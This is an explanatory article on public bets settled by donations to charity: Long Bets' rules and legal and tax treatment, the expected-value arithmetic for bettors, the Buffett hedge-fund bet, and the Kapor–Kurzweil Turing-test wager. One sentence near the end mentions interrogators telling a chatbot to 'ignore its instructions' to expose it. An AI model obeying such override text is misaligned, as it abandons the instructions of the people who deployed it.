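# Public bets settled by donations to charity

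## How a Long Bet works and why the winnings go to charity

In a charity-stakes bet, two people who disagree about the future wager money, and the winnings go to a charity the winner names. The best-known venue is Long Bets, a public register of long-term predictions and wagers. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, has run it since 2002. In its first bet, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took opposite sides on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Many people make similar bets without a register, by email or in blog comments, and many of these are about artificial intelligence.

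In the simplest version, two people bet and the loser donates to charity. In *Friendly Bets*, Jaquith (2007) imagined two Virginia legislators who disagree about how much revenue a bill will cost the state. The one who turns out to be wrong gives $100 to a charity the other chooses.

Some bettors agree on a single charity in advance. Michael Shermer, the publisher of the magazine Skeptic, has bet the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb $1,000 that scientific institutions will not confirm alien visitation by the end of 2030. Whoever wins, the stakes go to the Galileo Project Foundation; Loeb directs the Galileo Project. Because bettors on Long Bets pay at the start, the result will not change where any money goes, and only the two men's reputations are at stake. If only the loser pays, a single charity still gets the same sum either way, but the bettors care about the result because it decides which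 of them pays. In lopsided bets, one side donates any winnings and the other keeps them as cash, which makes the bet ordinary gambling for the second bettor.

### Why bet in public

People who make wrong predictions seldom face consequences. *Wanna Bet?*, the *Wired* feature that introduced Long Bets (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), described most predictions as talk with nothing at stake, which hardly anyone revisits except for the few correct ones whose authors want the credit. A bettor has to specify what will happen, because no sensible opponent will put money against a claim that could mean anything. The bet also needs a settlement date, when one side publicly loses money. The *New York Times* columnist John Tierney, quoted by Jaquith, wrote that public bets "discipline prophets".

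Scientists had been making such bets informally for centuries. In 1600, Johannes Kepler bet a rival that he could derive the orbit of Mars in eight days, but it took him five years. The theory group at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center kept a lab notebook that held about 60 wagers when Baer and colleagues described it, including one for dinner at an Indian restaurant. Bell Labs kept a similar book for decades, but it disappeared in 1990, and the earlier bets were lost because nobody had made a copy. That loss is a fair argument for keeping such records somewhere public.

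Enthusiasts most often cite the bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 Ehrlich bet that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Their prices fell by almost half, and Simon won. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* who started Long Bets with *Whole Earth Catalog* creator Stewart Brand, claims in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that this result "essentially eradicated" resource scarcity as an argument in the environmental debate. That claim is surely too strong, because ten years of prices for five metals is weak evidence about scarcity over a century, and plenty of people kept worrying about it. But Ehrlich could hardly dispute that he had lost, since he had chosen the metals and the date himself.

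### Kelly's bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

Kelly had a bet of his own running by then. In 1995 he interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, an author who opposed industrial technology and had smashed computers with a sledgehammer in protest. Sale expected civilization to collapse within 25 years, and Kelly offered to bet him $1,000 on the spot. According to Elon University's collection of predictions, Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of three disasters: the failure of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental damage. Kelly (2021) recounts in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* that the two men gave their checks to William Patrick, a book editor they had in common, and later asked him to decide the winner.

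Patrick ruled on December 31, 2020, and the decision was closer than Kelly had expected. Patrick gave the environmental round to Sale and the economic round to Kelly, and called the question of war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale. That put Sale slightly ahead, but Kelly won because Patrick read "convergence" to mean that all three disasters had to arrive together, and they had not. Kelly admitted that "close" was a poor word to bet on and called it completely arbitrary. He had improvised the sentence at the end of an interview 25 years earlier, and the $1,000 bet depended on how a friend interpreted it.

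Sale at first rejected the ruling and withheld the $1,000, but about a year later he changed his mind and agreed to pay $2,000. Reports that he lost and refused to pay omit this later agreement. The original checks probably offered little security, since an American bank need not honor a check more than six months old.

He was not the first loser to balk. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted a £500 wager from John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, and demonstrated the curvature along six miles of canal. Skeptic reports that Wallace had to take Hampden to court to collect. But in *Hampden v Walsh* (1876) an English court treated the bet as a void wager and allowed Hampden to recover his £500 from the man holding the stakes.

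Kelly opened his 2002 case for Long Bets with the example of his bet with Sale. That makes the bet the model for the project, though he did not call it the cause. Unlike the handshake bet with Sale, Long Bets had written terms, an institution to judge them, and stakes collected before the outcome was known.

### From prediction to grant

Stewart Brand and Kelly presented Long Bets at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in April 2002. Two grants from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos got it started, according to Business Insider. The founders first planned stricter terms than the ones that lasted. William Brand (2002), in *Charities sure winners from nonprofit's long shots* in the *Oakland Tribune*, gave the minimum stake as $1,000 and quoted Stewart Brand as wanting bets to run for at least 20 years. But one of the first bets, on whether most books sold would be printed on demand, came due in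 2010, and by 2008 Kelly was giving the minimum stake as $200.

According to *The Rules of Long Bets*, from the Long Now Foundation, a bet begins with a prediction, which the predictor pays $50 to publish. The outcome must be at least two years away, with no upper limit, and the subject must matter to society or science. The predictor must also write an argument for why the subject is important and why the prediction will come true. Everyone on the site uses their real name, including people who only vote or join the discussion, and nobody can change a vote once it is cast.

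A prediction may never become a bet. Anyone may challenge it by writing a counterargument, but the challenge becomes a bet only if the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on a stake, and the foundation approves. Jess Riedel, a commenter on Econlib's *A Betting Arena* (2010), pointed out that someone can post a prediction for $50 and then turn down every challenge. Riedel thought some of the standing predictions were almost certainly wrong. This weakens the accountability argument. A prediction with no bet on it still has a name and a date attached, but the predictor pays the same $50 whether or not it comes true.

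Each side of a bet stakes at least $200, and there is no maximum. The predictor gets credit for the publication fee, so at the minimum the challenger pays $200 and the predictor pays $150. The odds are always even, so both sides stake the same amount, and there are no partial wins. The foundation's reason is that a plain win or loss forces people to write clear terms. But a bettor who cares only about the money needs a better than 50% chance of winning to accept even odds. If one person gives some catastrophe a 20% chance and another gives it 1%, their disagreement is very large, but Long Bets gives them no sensible way to bet on whether it happens, because both would want to bet against it.

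Both bettors pay at the start. Their stakes are legally donations to the Long Now Foundation, which owns them from that moment. William Brand described the money as being in escrow, but in escrow a third party holds the money until the bet is decided and then has to send it where the agreement directs. Under the rules, the foundation invests the stakes in a mutual fund called Endowments and takes half the growth to run the service. If a pot of $2,000 grows by $1,000, the foundation keeps $500 and the charity eventually gets $2,500. For some bettors, tying up money on these terms is a serious concern.

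When the date arrives, the bettors settle the bet themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation decides. The foundation then makes a grant to the charity that the winner named when the bet began, though a living winner may pick a different charity when the bet is settled. If the winner has died and the charity has closed or changed beyond recognition, the foundation chooses the nearest substitute.

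In the rules, the foundation also warns that it "cannot legally guarantee" that the winnings will reach the winner's charity, though it says it has every reason to pay because the bet ends in public. The disclaimer is probably there because the bettors have already donated the money. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) compares Long Bets to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor pays into the account now, takes any tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants from it. The donor can only recommend grants because the money already belongs to the charity that runs the account. So bettors on Long Bets avoid the risk that Kelly took with Sale, but they have to trust the foundation, possibly for decades after their own deaths.

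The terms seem to have been stable since they were loosened early on. Nearly two decades after the launch, Business Insider reported the same fee, $200 minimum and two-year requirement.

### Gambling law

Kelly has said the winnings go to charity "to avoid laws against wagering". *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an essay on Gwern.net, also says the charity restriction keeps Long Bets legal in the United States.

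Gambling is mostly a matter of state law, which usually defines it by three elements: someone stakes a thing of value, chance decides the outcome, and the winner gets a prize. New York's definition also covers stakes on any future event outside the bettor's control, so arguing that prediction is a skill would not help forecasters much there.

Legal risk depends heavily on whether a person is betting or running the betting. New York punishes people who promote gambling but not ordinary players. California, where the Long Now Foundation is based, has a statute broad enough to cover bettors too, although it treats small private bets as minor offenses. Federal gambling statutes mainly target businesses. Two friends who bet $100 on an election face little risk in practice, and several states expressly permit social bets in which nobody takes a cut. The foundation overstates the law when it describes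 the United States as a nation that "outlaws private gambling". But a website that collected strangers' stakes, paid cash to the winners and kept part of the investment growth would look very much like an illegal gambling business, and the charity rule addresses this danger.

Because the winnings go to charity, neither bettor can win a prize. Both give their money away before the outcome is known and cannot get any of it back. Raising money for charity would not by itself be enough to avoid gambling regulation. Many states require a license for a church raffle, even though it also raises money for charity, because the winner keeps a prize.

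The obvious objection is that a winner gains something by sending the other side's $1,000 to a favorite charity, and a court could decide that this control is worth money. The objection is stronger when the bettor has close ties to the charity. Among the first bettors, Kurzweil named the Kurzweil Foundation, and the inventor Danny Hillis named the Long Now Foundation, which he had helped to found. Someone who was already going to give $1,000 to their chosen charity could also win the bet, skip the gift and be $1,000 better off. However, the winner of a Long Bet has no legal claim on the grant, and it is hard to call something a prize if the winner cannot demand it. The disclaimer may look like a weakness to the bettors, but it probably helps the foundation here. There seems to be no court decision on a bet of this kind, so the arrangement depends on a good argument and on prosecutors not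 wanting to challenge it.

### Taxes

The tax treatment favors betting for charity, most clearly for the loser. A bettor who stakes $1,000 on Long Bets is making a gift to a charity. If the bettor itemizes deductions and pays federal income tax at 24%, deducting the stake in the year of payment saves up to $240, win or lose. The winner should have no income to report, because the money passes from one charity to another, and gets no second deduction for the loser's half.

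The winner of a cash bet owes tax on the $1,000. The loser can deduct the loss only by itemizing, and only against gambling winnings, so someone who makes one bet and loses it deducts nothing. Under a change Congress made in July 2025, gamblers can count only 90% of their losses from the 2026 tax year, so someone who wins $10,000 and loses $10,000 in the same year still owes tax on $1,000.

The same law reduced the deduction for charitable gifts. Itemizers can now deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, so a bettor who earns $150,000 cannot deduct the first $750 each year. Most people do not itemize, and they can deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, excluding gifts to donor-advised funds. Whether a gift is deductible also depends on who receives it. Manifold, a forecasting site that has let users turn its play money into donations, tells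 them that their contributions are not deductible, because the company is a for-profit business.

Americans who want to bet cash on public events can now also use prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. In 2025 gambling regulators in Nevada, New Jersey and other states ordered the largest federally regulated one, Kalshi, to stop offering sports contracts. Kalshi replied that its contracts are financial derivatives, which the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees and the states may not regulate. Judges disagreed, and the litigation continued into 2026. The dispute doesn't directly affect Long Bets, which pays bettors nothing and has no contracts to trade, but charity is no longer the only lawful way to put money behind a forecast in public. However, an exchange matches anonymous traders and doesn't require them to write an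 argument, so it is a poor substitute for anyone who wants to hold a particular person to a particular claim.

### Nate Silver's offer

The winnings go to charity partly because of the law and partly because betting looks bad, particularly when journalists do it. Late in the 2012 presidential campaign, Nate Silver, whose forecasts appeared in the *New York Times*, gave Barack Obama roughly an 80% chance of beating Mitt Romney. The television host Joe Scarborough said on air that anyone who thought the race was not a toss-up was a joke. On Twitter, Silver proposed a bet in which Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would do so if Romney won.

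The paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, objected in a column titled "Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense". She thought the offer was inappropriate for a *Times* journalist and said it gave critics who already considered Silver a partisan more reason to attack him. She objected even though the money was for charity. She worried about a forecaster appearing to want one side to win, and any stake would have created that problem for Silver.

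The economist Alex Tabarrok answered on the blog *Marginal Revolution* that a bet is "a tax on bullshit", because betting costs more for people who do not believe what they are saying. If Scarborough sincerely thought the race was even, an ordinary $1,000 cash bet at even odds would cost him nothing on average. If he privately agreed with Silver's 80%, he should expect to lose $600, so agreeing to bet is some evidence of sincerity. Tabarrok replied to the charge of partisanship by arguing that Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, about four to one, and would then have had no reason to root for one of them.

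The argument is weaker for the bet that Silver actually offered. He took Obama's side at even odds, and the loser's money was to go to the Red Cross, so neither man could make money. A sincere Scarborough would have expected to pay $500 on average, and an insincere one $800. The tax on insincerity therefore shrinks to $300, and the sincere bettor now expects to lose money too.

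## What the bettors stand to gain or lose

Winning a charity-stakes bet can double the money a bettor directs to a cause. Someone who planned to give $1,000 to a charity could bet it first, and if they won, the charity would also receive the other side's $1,000. Whether this is a good plan depends on the chance of winning and on what the money would have earned elsewhere while the bet was open.

In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar), compared a Long Bet with a donor-advised fund that holds stocks until the bet ends. Suppose two people stake $1,000 each for ten years, and stocks return 7% a year. Each $1,000 grows to $1,967. The winner's charity gets both stakes and half the growth on them, or $2,967. Someone who puts $1,000 in the fund instead has $1,967 to give.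 A bettor who is certain to win therefore sends about 50% more to charity by betting, while the loser's chosen charity gets nothing.

Let G be the growth factor, the amount that each invested dollar grows to (1.967 in this example). Two staked dollars grow by 2(G − 1), and the foundation takes half of that. The winner's charity gets 2 + (G − 1), which is G + 1, for each dollar the winner staked. Without the bet it would have got G. If p is the chance of winning, betting sends more to the charity on average when p(G + 1) > G, or

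p > G/(G + 1).

If investments return 7% a year, a bettor needs a 66% chance of winning to break even on a ten-year bet, and an 86% chance over 27 years, the term of the Turing-test bet. Although the odds are even, a ten-year bet makes financial sense for both sides only if one thinks the event at least 66% likely and the other thinks it at most 34% likely. Kaufman found it surprising that an organization promoting long-term thinking would charge a fee that falls so heavily on long bets.

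### What the fund earns

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has recorded thousands of forecasts, was more pessimistic in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Branwen assumed that the stakes grow at 3% a year while the stock market returns 7%. After t years the winner's charity gets 2(1.03)^t for each dollar the winner staked, so betting is worthwhile only if

2p(1.03)^t > (1.07)^t.

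Over ten years, a bettor needs a 73% chance of winning to match the market on average. After about 18 years, even a certain win would fall short, because money in the market would have grown to more than twice as much as money in the fund, and winning at most doubles what the stake has grown to. On these assumptions, the winner of the Turing-test bet would send $4.44 to charity for each dollar staked, but could have sent $6.21 by investing it in the market instead.

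The two models differ in how fast the stakes grow. In Kaufman's, the stakes earn the full market return and the foundation takes its half of the growth at the end, so the winner's charity comes out one dollar ahead for each dollar staked, however long the bet runs. In Branwen's, the stakes fall further behind the market every year. Kaufman's result depends on the foundation waiting until the end, but the foundation describes in its rules drawing off half the growth while the other half accrues, which sounds more like a regular withdrawal. If it takes half of a 7% return every year, the stakes grow at 3.5%, and Kaufman's model gives nearly the same results as Branwen's.

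| Length of bet | 7% return, half the growth taken at the end | 7% return, half taken every year | Stakes grow at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 53% | 54% |
| 5 years | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| 10 years | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| 18 years | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| 27 years | 86% | impossible | impossible |

Branwen's 3% was a guess, and an optimistic one by his own account, because the foundation's half comes out of the fund's return. If the stakes did not grow at all, no bet much longer than ten years could be worthwhile. The foundation told Branwen that it would publish a review of the fund's performance at the end of 2017, but it does not seem to have published any returns. Kaufman, apparently writing in a comment under his own post, accepts that the foundation invests more conservatively than he had assumed. Branwen's figures are therefore probably closer to the truth, and anyone considering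 staking a large sum for 20 years should ask to see the returns first.

In both models, the bettor would otherwise invest the money and give it later. Someone who thinks a charity can do more with $1,000 today than with $1,070 next year loses even more by betting.

Bettors who trust each other can avoid the fee. In *Long Term Bets*, Kaufman recommends Long Bets mainly for people with very little trust in each other. With a bit more trust, they can put their stakes in a shared investment account and give it all to the winner. The winner then gets 2G for each dollar staked, so the bet is worth making for anyone with more than a 50% chance of winning.

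### When the bettor likes both charities

So far the loser's money has counted as wasted, but it still goes to a charity, and the loser may think well of that charity. Suppose a bettor believes that a dollar given to the rival's charity does a fraction v as much good as a dollar given to their own. Losing is then worth v(G + 1) instead of nothing, and the bettor needs only

p > (G/(G + 1) − v)/(1 − v).

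On Kaufman's assumptions, the chance of winning that makes a ten-year bet at 7% worth taking depends on v, the value the bettor places on a dollar to the rival's charity relative to a dollar to their own. If v is 0.5, the bettor needs at least a 33% chance. If v is above about 0.66, the bet is worth taking even if they are sure to lose, because losing also brings the rival's $1,000 into charity. If the bettor thinks the rival's charity does harm, v is negative. At −1, where each dollar to the rival's charity undoes a dollar to their own, they need at least an 83% chance of winning.

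The difference between winning and losing is (1 − v)(G + 1) for each dollar staked. On a $1,000 stake over ten years, that is $2,967 if the bettor places no value on the rival's charity (v = 0) and $297 if v is 0.9. If both bettors name the Against Malaria Foundation, v is 1 and the money gives them no incentive to forecast correctly. The argument that a stake keeps forecasters honest is therefore weakest for bettors who agree about where the money should go.

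These results also assume that the rival would otherwise have kept the $1,000. A commenter on *Long Bets by Confidence Level* pointed out that what the rival would have done with the money might matter to the bettor. If the rival would have invested it and given it to the charity they chose for the bet, the bet creates no new donation. Without the bet, the two charities would have received $3,934 between them after ten years. With it, one charity gets $2,967 and the Long Now Foundation gets $967. A bettor with a v of 0.5 then needs a 99% chance of winning instead of 33%, and with a v much above 0.5 even a certain win isn't enough. So a bettor who wants to do good by betting should look for an opponent who doesn't usually give to charity.

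### Buffett against the hedge funds

The largest Long Bet was a bad deal by the bettor's own estimate of the odds, but he made it anyway. In May 2006 the investor Warren Buffett, then chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, offered to bet anyone $500,000 that an S&P 500 index fund would beat a collection of hedge funds over ten years. Such an index fund holds shares in about 500 of the largest American companies and charges low fees. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How Warren Buffett won his multi-million dollar long bet*, nobody accepted until July 2007, when Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners wrote to Buffett.

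The bet ran from January 1, 2008, to the end of 2017. For Buffett to win, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet*, the S&P 500 had to outperform "a portfolio of funds of hedge funds" after all fees. Protégé picked five funds of funds, which invest in hedge funds, and never named them publicly, though Buffett saw their audits. Investors in such funds pay two layers of fees. Carol Loomis, a *Fortune* editor and friend of Buffett's, calculated that these investors would keep at most 76% of the gains and also pay 2.5% of their capital every year.

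Each side paid $318,250 for Treasury bonds that would be worth $500,000 in ten years, a return of 4.56% a year. According to Kelly, Buffett put his chances of winning at 60% and Protégé put its chances at 85%. Invested at 7% a year instead, $318,250 would have grown to about $626,000, so Buffett needed a 63% chance of winning the $1 million for the bet to be worth more to charity on average. Because the foundation never held the stakes, both sides gave it a contribution at the start instead of the usual fee.

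By late 2012 the bonds had risen to almost their full value, and holding them for another five years would have earned less than 1% a year. Loomis (2013) reported in *Buffett pulls ahead in wager against hedge funds* that the two sides had agreed to sell them for nearly $1 million and buy Berkshire Hathaway shares. Buffett guaranteed that the winning charity would get at least $1 million even if the shares fell. By early 2015 the shares had risen to about $1.68 million, according to *Berkshire's Buffett adds to his lead in $1 million bet* (Loomis, 2015).

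Buffett fell behind in the first year, 2008, when the index fund lost 37% and Protégé's funds lost 23.9%. He took the lead in the fifth year, and Seides conceded in May 2017, more than seven months before the bet ended. Seides thought Buffett had been lucky, because the S&P 500 had done far better than expected, and guessed that a second ten-year bet against Buffett would have better than even odds of winning.

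Fortune's *Warren Buffett Just Won a $1 Million Bet* (2017) and the foundation both say the index fund returned 7.1% a year over the decade, and the foundation gives 2.2% for the hedge funds. The 7.1% seems to cover only nine years. The index fund had gained 85.4% by the end of 2016, which is 7.1% a year, and the S&P 500 returned almost 22% in 2017. That puts the ten-year return at about 8.5% a year, so Buffett won by more than the usual account suggests.

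On February 16, 2018, Buffett and the foundation's director presented a check for $2.2 million to Girls Inc. of Omaha, whose annual budget was $2.8 million. The Associated Press's *Buffett wins 10-year, $1M bet with hedge fund managers* (2018) reported that the charity would invest the money and spend the income on Protégé House, a home for young women leaving foster care. If Protégé had won, the money would have gone to Absolute Return for Kids, a charity in London. Buffett's own $318,250 would have grown to about $720,000 in the index fund, roughly a third of what Girls Inc. received. The difference came partly from Protégé's stake and partly from the rise in Berkshire shares after 2012.

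### What most bettors get

In an online discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software accepted Kaufman's arithmetic but argued that nobody makes a Long Bet to get more money to a charity. Buffett was buying "a clear, visible test of contrasting views", and the bet was in the news on and off for ten years. Bettors who like the foundation may also regard its half of the growth, which Kaufman had valued at zero, as another donation. It would be hard to find a donor-advised fund willing to look after $1,000 for 150 years, let alone judge a bet at the end of it.

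This is a good account of what Buffett did, but it is less convincing for someone who bets $500 and isn't famous, because hardly anyone will hear about the bet. When Branwen audited Long Bets in 2017, no bet except Buffett's had received much publicity. The site had registered 29 bets in 15 years, most of them soon after the launch, and nine had finished. Apart from Buffett's, the bets still running had only $41,800 at stake in total.

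Branwen also counted over three times as many false predictions as true ones among expired predictions. People who publish a prediction presumably think it more likely than not, so this suggests serious overconfidence. But one person did the count and left out the hardest cases, and the predictions needed no opponent. Some predictors may have made bold claims more to get attention than because they believed them.

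Branwen had $1,200 to stake and tried to win money for the Against Malaria Foundation by offering to bet against four predictions on Long Bets, including one that people would be able to "fax" clothing and jewelry by 2020. When Branwen wrote up the results, only one of the four predictors had started to negotiate, the one who expected Turkey's president to be convicted or flee the country. Branwen concluded that the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, should either close it or overhaul it, starting with the even odds and the conservative fund. People have registered bets since then, including Shermer's with Loeb, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

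### Play money and charity money

Bettors who cannot keep their winnings might also put less work into being right. The best evidence on this comes from *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), which compared two websites where people traded on the results of American football games. Traders on TradeSports used real money, while those on NewsFutures used play money. NewsFutures traders could not lose real money, but those with the most play money could bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For 208 games over 14 weeks in 2003, the researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on game day, without telling the traders.

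The two sites were almost equally accurate. On average, the real-money market gave the losing team a 43.9% probability of winning and the play-money market gave it 43.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people, where play money ranked 11th and real money 12th. They suggested that real money gives people more reason to do research, while play-money markets give the most influence to traders who have been right before. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but the method was simple and the paper gives the numbers in full.

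The result is weak evidence about a bet between two people. About 100 traders took part in each game on NewsFutures and could correct each other's mistakes, while a lone bettor has nobody to do so. The traders also learned the results every week, but someone with a 20-year bet may never find out. Football fans had little reason to misstate their views, unlike a pundit defending a public position. The play-money traders could also look up the odds that bookmakers, whose customers bet real money, had already set on every game. A long-term prediction about technology usually has no such odds to copy. The researchers also didn't test charity stakes, where the loser pays real money but the winner keeps none.

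In 2007 Servan-Schreiber and a partner started Bet2Give, a market where people bet real money and the winners chose which charities received their winnings. People could bet on elections or on whether Boeing would deliver its 787 airliner late. The site has since closed.

Manifold tried something similar with play money. In May 2022 it began letting users turn 100 units of its currency, mana, into a $1 donation, so that they could bet something of real value without breaking financial regulations. From January 2024 it capped donations at $10,000 a month (Manifold, 2023), though in the median month users had given well under $5,000. That spring it cut the rate to $1 for every 1,000 mana while it prepared to offer cash prizes. Henri, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the donations came out of a grant that Manifold could spend only on charity. If so, winners chose which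 charity got the money but did not add to the total donated.

In March 2025 Manifold told its investors that it had dropped the cash prizes and returned to play money. In July 2025 it processed a batch of payments labeled "Final User Donations", which seems to have ended the program. Manifold now tells users that they cannot convert mana to cash, and its list of uses for mana does not include giving it to charity.

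## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet: writing terms that can be judged

The first bet on Long Bets has about three years left to run. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil challenged him. The stakes total $20,000. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor helped to found, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

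The test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, each trying to seem human, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing left many details open, including how expert the judges should be, and Kapor and Kurzweil spent months negotiating them.

### What each man argued in 2002

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that much of what they know about having a body, perceiving things and feeling emotions is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A computer could not learn it from books, so a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human life. He allowed that a computer might get a perfect SAT score or win *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. He also doubted that the brain is just an information processor, because hormones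 regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought. Finally, he pointed to the field's record in the 1980s, when investors poured money into expert systems, programs that were supposed to match human specialists, and many of the companies failed.

Kurzweil treated hardware and software separately. He estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that rate before 2020, and a Chinese supercomputer passed it in 2013. For the software, he expected scientists to work out how the brain operates and copy it. They had already modeled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he thought that within 20 to 25 years they could send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He also thought that once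 a machine had basic language skills, it could teach itself by reading everything.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) conceded that most human experience is not book learning, but replied that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people. He also thought a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it must invent and defend a life story, while the people it competes with can remember theirs.

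Neither man foresaw how machines would learn to hold a conversation. Today's large language models learned mostly from text, a method Kapor thought would produce only an idiot savant. They do not copy the brain region by region, and nobody has built the scanners Kurzweil predicted.

### How the test works

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third with a middle-ground view. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member. If either man is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with a person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay.

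The committee picks three judges and three human participants, whom the judges must not know even by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages for two hours with each of the three humans and with the computer, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. Everyone may lie about their history, since a computer that had to tell the truth about its own would be identified at once.

Afterward each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must persuade at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three humans. Suppose the judges give these ranks:

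| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Human 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Human 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 is lower than Human 1's but higher than the other two humans', so it meets the ranking condition. It passes if at least two judges also labeled it human. The ranking condition guards against generous judges, who could label all four candidates human but would still have to rank one of them last.

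The rules settle several points that could have caused disputes. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. The computer may simulate neurons but may not contain living ones. The humans may not have neural implants or genetic enhancements, and they may not use a computer to boost their intelligence. Read literally, the ban on computer use might exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work, though the committee would presumably apply it only during the interviews.

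### How many trials a machine must pass

The interviews and votes described above make up one trial, and a test session has at least three trials. The rules do not cover what happens if the computer passes some trials and fails others.

This matters a great deal because one trial with three judges is a noisy measurement. Imagine a machine so convincing that the judges can only guess. Each judge ranks the four candidates at random and labels only the lowest one a machine. All four candidates then have the same chance of meeting the ranking condition. The two with the highest medians always meet it, and ties let in another quarter of a candidate on average, so the machine's chance is 2.25 out of 4, or about 56%. (If it meets the ranking condition, it has also fooled at least two judges, because two last places would give it a median of 1, which is too low.)

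A machine that nobody can tell from a person would therefore fail 44% of trials. Its chance of passing a session of three trials would be 18% if it had to pass all three, 59% if it had to pass at least two, and 92% if one were enough. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so its third member could end up deciding the bet by choosing among these rules.

Kurzweil can improve his chances by asking for tests early. He wins if any computer passes before the deadline, so a failed session costs him only the expense of running it, while Kapor has nothing to gain from an early test. The foundation does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. If two passes out of three were enough, the same perfectly convincing machine would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions.

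### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language, and a third of the judges thought it was human after five-minute conversations. People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet.

Kurzweil declined the victory. He objected that the persona gave the chatbot an excuse for its mistakes, which in effect restricted the conversation, and that five minutes was short enough to fool naive judges. When he tried the chatbot himself, it repeated itself word for word, lost track of what he had said, and could not tell him how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that this was not the test he and Kapor had agreed on.

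In *The Singularity Is Near*, his book about the future of machine intelligence, Kurzweil had predicted a period of premature announcements that informed observers, probably including himself, would debunk. He also thought that machines would cross the real threshold long before everyone agreed they had.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, made a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person 73% of the time. A scientific journal published the work in May 2026, with a longer experiment added, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

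The five-minute experiments used 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, won 56% of its games, close to chance. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, the two models won 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the participants could spot a weak machine most of the time.

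In the longer experiment, 205 online participants chatted for 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama won 56%, down from 65% in five-minute games with the same kind of participants. The extra time may have helped people catch it, though the drop is small enough to be chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that can fool people for 15 minutes could do so for two hours.

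| Test | Conversation | Candidates | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, original | 5 minutes, both at once | 1 human, 1 AI | Students and online participants |
| Jones and Bergen, longer | 15 minutes, both at once | 1 human, 1 AI | Online participants |
| The bet | 2 hours with each | 3 humans, 1 computer | Three people the committee picks |

The bet gives each judge eight times as long per conversation as the longer experiment and lets the judge concentrate on one candidate at a time. The judges will probably also be more skilled. In the five-minute experiments, most interrogators made small talk. The most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the AI to ignore its instructions, and a committee that included Kapor would surely want judges who knew those tricks. Jones and Bergen left tests with experts and tests lasting hours to future work. They found that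 people who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than anyone else, but that is little evidence about professionals. In one respect the bet is easier for the machine, because a judge who guesses will pick it out one time in four instead of one time in two.

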